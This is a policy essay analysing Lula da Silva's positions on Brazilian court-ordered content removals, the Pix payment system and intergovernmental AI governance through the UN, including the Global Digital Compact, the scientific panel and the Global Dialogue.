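Brazilian critics had objected to Moraes's powers long before Trump took an interest. In March 2019 the Supreme Court's president opened an inquiry into false news and threats against the court and chose Moraes to run it, without the usual random draw. The court was thus the alleged victim, investigator and judge. A month later, Moraes ordered the magazine *Crusoé* to take down an article linking the court's president to a corruption case, then withdrew the order after a public outcry.

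In May 2023 the Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes made the messaging service Telegram delete a message to its users that attacked the platform bill, and send them another calling the first disinformation. Whatever its faults, the original message was a company's opinion about pending legislation, and it is hard to see what law it would have broken if printed as a leaflet.

Critics also object to orders that block whole accounts instead of removing individual posts, because a block punishes what a person has said and also prevents anything they might say later, most of it legal. Some orders were sealed, which made them hard for the public to assess.

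Moraes's defenders point out that Bolsonaro's supporters organised the January 2023 attack on government buildings openly on social media. Courts have since convicted hundreds of people over it. If someone repeatedly uses an account to incite violence, removing one post at a time may be too slow. Other Supreme Court judges have upheld many of his decisions, so he was not acting entirely alone.

The dispute is over whether court-ordered removals enforce existing law or suppress lawful speech, and neither side can settle it with examples it selected itself. A fair test would need all the orders since 2019, with the judge's reasons. In April 2024 a committee of the US House of Representatives published dozens of sealed orders, but Brazil's Supreme Court replied that these were mainly instructions to platforms and that the decisions explaining them were in the case files.

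Lula's description of regulation would be largely right if most orders named a specific post and crime, lasted a limited time and survived an appeal to judges outside the inquiry. The critics would be right if many orders blocked whole accounts indefinitely without naming an offence, or if judges treated similar posts from left and right differently. The 2025 liability ruling could be assessed by counting how many posts platforms delete after a notice, and how many of those a court later finds legal.

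Lula's claim that regulation only applies existing law fits some of the known cases but not all. Brazil was entitled to make X obey its courts, and some of the content at issue was plainly criminal. But the *Crusoé* and Telegram orders applied to journalism and political argument.

### The 2026 speech

In September 2026 Lula extended the argument to payments. According to IstoÉ's *Lula na ONU* (2026), he said his government would not accept pressure to change the public character of Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, and presented it as a tool of financial inclusion. The central bank launched Pix in 2020 and runs it. People can send money for free at any hour, and most Brazilian adults use it.

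Pix was one subject of the Section 301 investigation. The United States objects that Brazil's central bank both runs Pix and regulates its competitors, and that it requires large banks to offer the service. The central bank also suspended WhatsApp's payment service in 2020, a few months before Pix began. The central bank does have a conflict of interest, but foreign-owned banks and payment companies can take part in Pix, and the US Federal Reserve runs its own instant-payment service. Pix makes a better case for sovereignty than the account-blocking orders do, because it doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

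Lula also attacked online betting companies and linked their growth to problems in Brazilian families, IstoÉ reported. The central bank had estimated that people receiving Bolsa Família, the main income support for poor households, sent R$3 billion to betting companies through Pix in August 2024. Lula's position is awkward because, although Congress legalised sports betting in 2018, before he returned to office, he signed the 2023 law under which his government licenses and taxes the companies. He could fairly say that rules are better than an unregulated market, but the harm he described continued under his own rules.

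His remark about "techno-oligarchs" built on a line from the year before. He had closed his 2025 speech by imagining what Pope Francis and the former Uruguayan president José Mujica, who had both died that year, might have told the Assembly, including that people can defeat "false prophets and oligarchs who exploit fear and monetise hatred". The word "oligarchs" implies that the owners of technology companies hold political power as well as wealth. This description fits Musk best, because he challenged a Brazilian court and then served in Trump's administration. It fits less well the owners of companies that lobby against a bill but obey the law once it passes.

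According to IstoÉ, Lula called for rules on both AI and digital platforms. Regulating the two together makes some sense, because the same companies often own both and AI can produce disinformation cheaply. But a law written for users' posts does not easily fit a chatbot's answers, which have no separate author to hold responsible.

Trump, who spoke next, told the Assembly that AI should be called "superintelligence", Terra reported. The new name emphasized what the technology can do, whereas Lula had spoken about who should restrain it. In August 2025, Trump had already threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminate against American companies. Because Brazil depends on foreign chips, this threat could make it riskier for the country to regulate platforms.

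## The argument for AI governance through the UN

Lula da Silva ended the AI passage of his 2024 speech with a remedy for concentrated AI power, calling for "intergovernmental governance of Artificial Intelligence, in which all States have a seat". In intergovernmental governance, states negotiate and decide the rules. The main alternative is multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside states.

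### What Lula proposed

Lula had used nearly the same words in June 2024 as a guest at the G7 summit. Verdélio, a reporter for the state news agency Agência Brasil, quoted him complaining that existing institutions "perpetuate privileges". The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers the year before, and Brazil had no vote on it.

In 2025 Lula da Silva changed his wording, saying that Brazil was counting on "multilateral governance in line with the Global Digital Compact" to reduce the risks of AI. "Multilateral" means much the same as "intergovernmental". But the Compact also gives companies and civil society a role, so Lula was accepting a larger one for them than his 2024 sentence suggested.

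Neither speech described an institution to govern AI. Lula did not say whether the UN should draft a treaty, license AI models, inspect data centres or only host talks. In 2025 he proposed a new council, linked to the General Assembly, to monitor countries' climate commitments, but he proposed nothing comparable for AI.

In 2024 he also called for a comprehensive review of the UN Charter. He told the Assembly that states had amended it only four times, although the UN had grown from 51 members to 193. He wanted a stronger General Assembly, a larger role for the Economic and Social Council in development and climate policy, and changes to the Security Council's membership and veto. These reforms matter for AI governance because a seat at the UN gives a country little influence if a few powerful members can overrule the organisation.

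Charter reform is a poor way to pursue AI policy, however, because each of the Security Council's five permanent members can block an amendment by refusing to ratify it. For two decades, Brazil has campaigned alongside Germany, India and Japan for a permanent seat. In August 2025 the four countries complained that the latest session of talks on Council reform had produced no substantial outcome, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Assembly carried the talks over again in 2026, the United Nations reported. The Assembly can set up forums and expert bodies by resolution, so AI governance need not wait for these talks.

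### Brazil and the Pact for the Future

In *President Lula's speech at the Summit of the Future opening*, given on the day the Assembly adopted the Pact, Lula da Silva (2024) called the Compact "a starting point for inclusive digital governance". He praised the Pact for addressing developing countries' debt and international taxation, and for creating a forum where heads of government would meet the leaders of international financial institutions. But he said that "ambition and audacity" were still lacking.

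Two days later, Lula criticized the Pact more harshly in the General Debate. He said its "difficult approval" showed a weakening capacity to negotiate, and its "limited scope" was typical of a time when governments settle for feasible commitments that achieve too little.

His praise partly shows what Brazil wanted from the negotiations. Brazil belongs to the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It had also prioritized taxing the very rich and reforming international lenders during its G20 presidency. The Compact also supports cultural and linguistic diversity in AI, which Lula had requested at the G7, although many other developing countries wanted this too.

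The approval was certainly difficult. The official record of the UN General Assembly's *3rd plenary meeting* (2024) shows that Russia tried to amend the text on the morning of its adoption. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Vershinin, complained that delegations had never negotiated it together paragraph by paragraph. On behalf of Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua, he proposed wording that stressed that UN decisions are intergovernmental and barred interference in countries' internal affairs.

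The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. Mexico supported the motion, arguing that nobody had raised the amendment during the negotiations and that other countries had also given up changes they wanted. Venezuela replied that governments had raised the substance of the amendment but the negotiators had ignored it. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Brazil voted in favour, and China abstained. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote.

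Brazil helped block an amendment that contained the word "intergovernmental", which Lula used in his own demand two days later. The two positions were consistent because the vote was about whether to reopen a finished compromise, and the amendment's ban on interference could have helped governments deflect criticism of their human rights records. African leadership of the motion also weakened Vershinin's claim to be protecting the Global South from Western pressure.

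### What the Compact contains on AI

In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments recognised a need for AI governance with "full and equal representation of all countries" and "meaningful participation of all stakeholders". They gave the UN an "important role" in supporting such governance but did not put the UN in charge.

They also agreed that a fair digital economy requires "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". This is close to Lula's complaint, but they included no measures against any company. They promised developing countries cooperation on training, data, open AI models and affordable computing power, but left the funding to voluntary contributions.

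The Compact covers only non-military uses, so it does not advance Lula's demand that AI be "above all" a tool for peace. It also includes a commitment to refrain from internet shutdowns and "measures that target Internet access". This was awkward for Brazil, which was blocking X when it joined the consensus, although blocking one service is much narrower than cutting off the internet.

The main practical results were two promises: an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

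### The panel and the Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set out how the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI would work. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe dangers but not tell governments what to do about them.

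The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments and other stakeholders. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules, inspect companies or impose penalties, and both may address only non-military AI.

Both also have little money. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and encouraged donors to cover travel for delegates from developing countries, whose attendance may therefore depend on donations.

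The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank created a possible conflict of interest. Two members are from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil society project unrelated to Brazil's competition authority. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN members to the same table, though by CADE's count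 not all of them attended.

The panel presented its first report there. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The report traces the divide between countries partly to their access to AI and partly to their capacity to influence how it develops, which supports Lula's view that using foreign AI is not enough. Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's evidence.

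Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair of the Dialogue, had hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. He was referring to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. The result was much more modest. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN's digital technology office, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

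- AI could help development if countries weigh its benefits against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills limit which countries can benefit.
- Governments and developers must protect human rights, especially children's.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would dispute these points, and none requires companies to change what they do. The UN says on its page about the Dialogue that every country now "has a seat at the table of AI". Lula therefore has much of the universal membership he wanted, but he does not yet have the governance.

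### The BRICS statement

Brazil also sought support outside the UN. At the BRICS summit that Lula hosted in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the group's leaders adopted a statement on AI governance. They defended each country's right to set its own rules and called for a global effort with the UN at its centre. The statement gave Lula's position the backing of China, India and Russia, though it is not binding.

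These two aims can conflict, because global rules are useful largely for limiting what governments can do, and the BRICS leaders wanted to protect national freedom of action. The aims are compatible if the UN sets a few minimum standards and leaves the rest to national law, but neither Lula nor BRICS specified what those standards should be.

China, too, supports the UN while pursuing other initiatives. CEBRI's *Discursos do Brasil, Estados Unidos e China na Assembleia Geral* (2025) noted that the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, used his speech that September to promote a new international organisation for AI cooperation. Tanner and colleagues reported that 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish it by July 2026, and that China planned to base it in Shanghai.

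### All countries or the leading ones first

Washington has sometimes supported UN work on AI. The Biden administration sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in March 2024 and joined the consensus on the Pact that September. At the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), a US delegate welcomed the Pact but said it created no obligations under international law. China, by contrast, called at the same meeting for the UN to keep a "leading role" and for universally recognised rules.

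On 24 September 2025, the day after Lula's speech, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the Assembly appointed the scientific panel five months later, the US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technology.

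That accusation exaggerates the powers of two bodies that can only issue reports and hold discussions, and it persuaded few governments. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. But a large majority cannot make the United States comply, and most of the leading AI developers are American.

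This is the main argument for starting with the countries that host those developers. Two governments can reach an agreement more easily than 193, and the United States and China control most of the world's AI computing power. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. In November Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

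Lula's side can answer that countries left out of the drafting may find the result unfair, as Brazil did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union drafted much of the treaty together before taking it to the UN. Most countries eventually joined, so starting with the leading powers can work. But the treaty allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring them. Brazil considered this discriminatory and did not join until 1998. A US–Chinese agreement could similarly restrict who may build advanced AI while leaving both countries free to continue.

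The United States and China probably have to agree first on limits for the most advanced systems, because nobody else can enforce those limits on them. Involving other countries matters more once a system spreads. An open-weight model can run anywhere, so preventing its misuse needs cooperation from many governments. Tanner and colleagues reported that experts at a July 2026 meeting doubted the General Assembly would achieve much that September unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models.

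Smaller groups of countries are another alternative to the UN, besides a US–China deal. By mid-2026, Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain pact, had grown to 24 parties, including Argentina and Chile but still not Brazil. If many such groups make the important decisions, a country outside them has more reason to want a UN forum, but the forum has less left to decide.

### Governments or all stakeholders

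Lula's demand for intergovernmental governance fits poorly with Brazil's tradition of involving people outside government in internet policy. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee has guided the country's internet policy since 1995, and government representatives hold only nine of its 21 seats. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, showed that the United States had spied on Lula's successor, Dilma Rousseff. Her government responded by hosting NETmundial, a global meeting on internet governance, in São Paulo in April 2014.

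At NETmundial, governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts worked on the final statement together. Speakers from each group queued at separate microphones and took turns. The statement was not binding, and Russia and Cuba objected to the process. The steering committee organised a follow-up meeting, NETmundial+10, in April 2024. Participants there produced guidelines for giving affected groups a real say, including in negotiations between governments. Less than five months later, Lula made his demand at the UN for intergovernmental AI governance.

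Supporters of the NETmundial approach have reason to worry about a process that only states control. Companies and researchers know more than most diplomats about how AI works, and civil society groups can raise abuses that governments would rather ignore. One of Russia's objections to the Pact was about the participation of non-governmental organisations in the UN's work.

Governments may also have different priorities from other groups. In the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Capacity-building is a reasonable priority for countries with little AI of their own, but talks among governments alone could leave too little time for controlling dangerous systems.

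Lula's side replies that taking part in a discussion is different from having a vote. Voters can remove an elected government but not the head of a foreign AI company. The internet is also a poor precedent for AI governance, because it depends on network operators voluntarily using the same technical standards. An AI company owns its model and can profit from weak rules, so a process that needs its consent may protect it from regulation.

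Large companies already have good access to governments. In July 2026 ITU helped launch a commission of about 44 members that brings together executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies with heads of state and UN officials. Few of the world's governments are represented at that level. Open participation can therefore favour those with the most money and staff.

A workable compromise would let companies, experts and civil society comment publicly on drafts, while governments made the binding decisions. Lula has not set out such a procedure, but it would fit the Compact he endorsed and Brazil's experience at home. The compromise would be less reassuring to people whose governments don't represent them, since an authoritarian state would have the same vote as a democracy.

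### Legitimacy, speed and enforcement

Lula told the Summit of the Future that most international institutions lack "the authority and means of implementation to enforce their decisions". He treated this as a reason to reform them, but until they are reformed, it is also a serious reason to doubt that they can govern AI as he proposes.

The UN has been slow as well. Nearly 22 months passed between the adoption of the Compact and the first Dialogue, and agreeing how the panel and Dialogue would work took eleven of them. The panel reported that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. At that rate, it would have doubled at least three times between the Compact's adoption and the first Dialogue.

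National and regional law can at least impose penalties, but it isn't always quick. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, then in 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The United States could act faster against developers in its territory, but in June 2026 the Trump administration chose a voluntary arrangement that lets companies give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release.

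Lula's supporters can argue that governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write, and that shared evidence can help governments agree on a treaty. Climate policy offers a precedent, since governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, received its first report in 1990 and adopted a climate convention in 1992. The AI panel could work faster in one respect, because its mandate does not require governments to approve its report, whereas they negotiate the climate panel's main summaries line by line.

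The UN climate convention is only a partly encouraging precedent, since global emissions kept rising for decades after it was adopted. Broad participation produced an agreement but did not make countries change quickly. For AI, a slow process could still help with training people, setting technical standards and sharing evidence. It is poorly suited to an emergency, such as the discovery that a widely used model can help people attack power grids. The government with authority over the developer would then have to act first and inform the others.

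The UN's next chance to go beyond discussion is in 2027. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May, and its co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens that September, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue.
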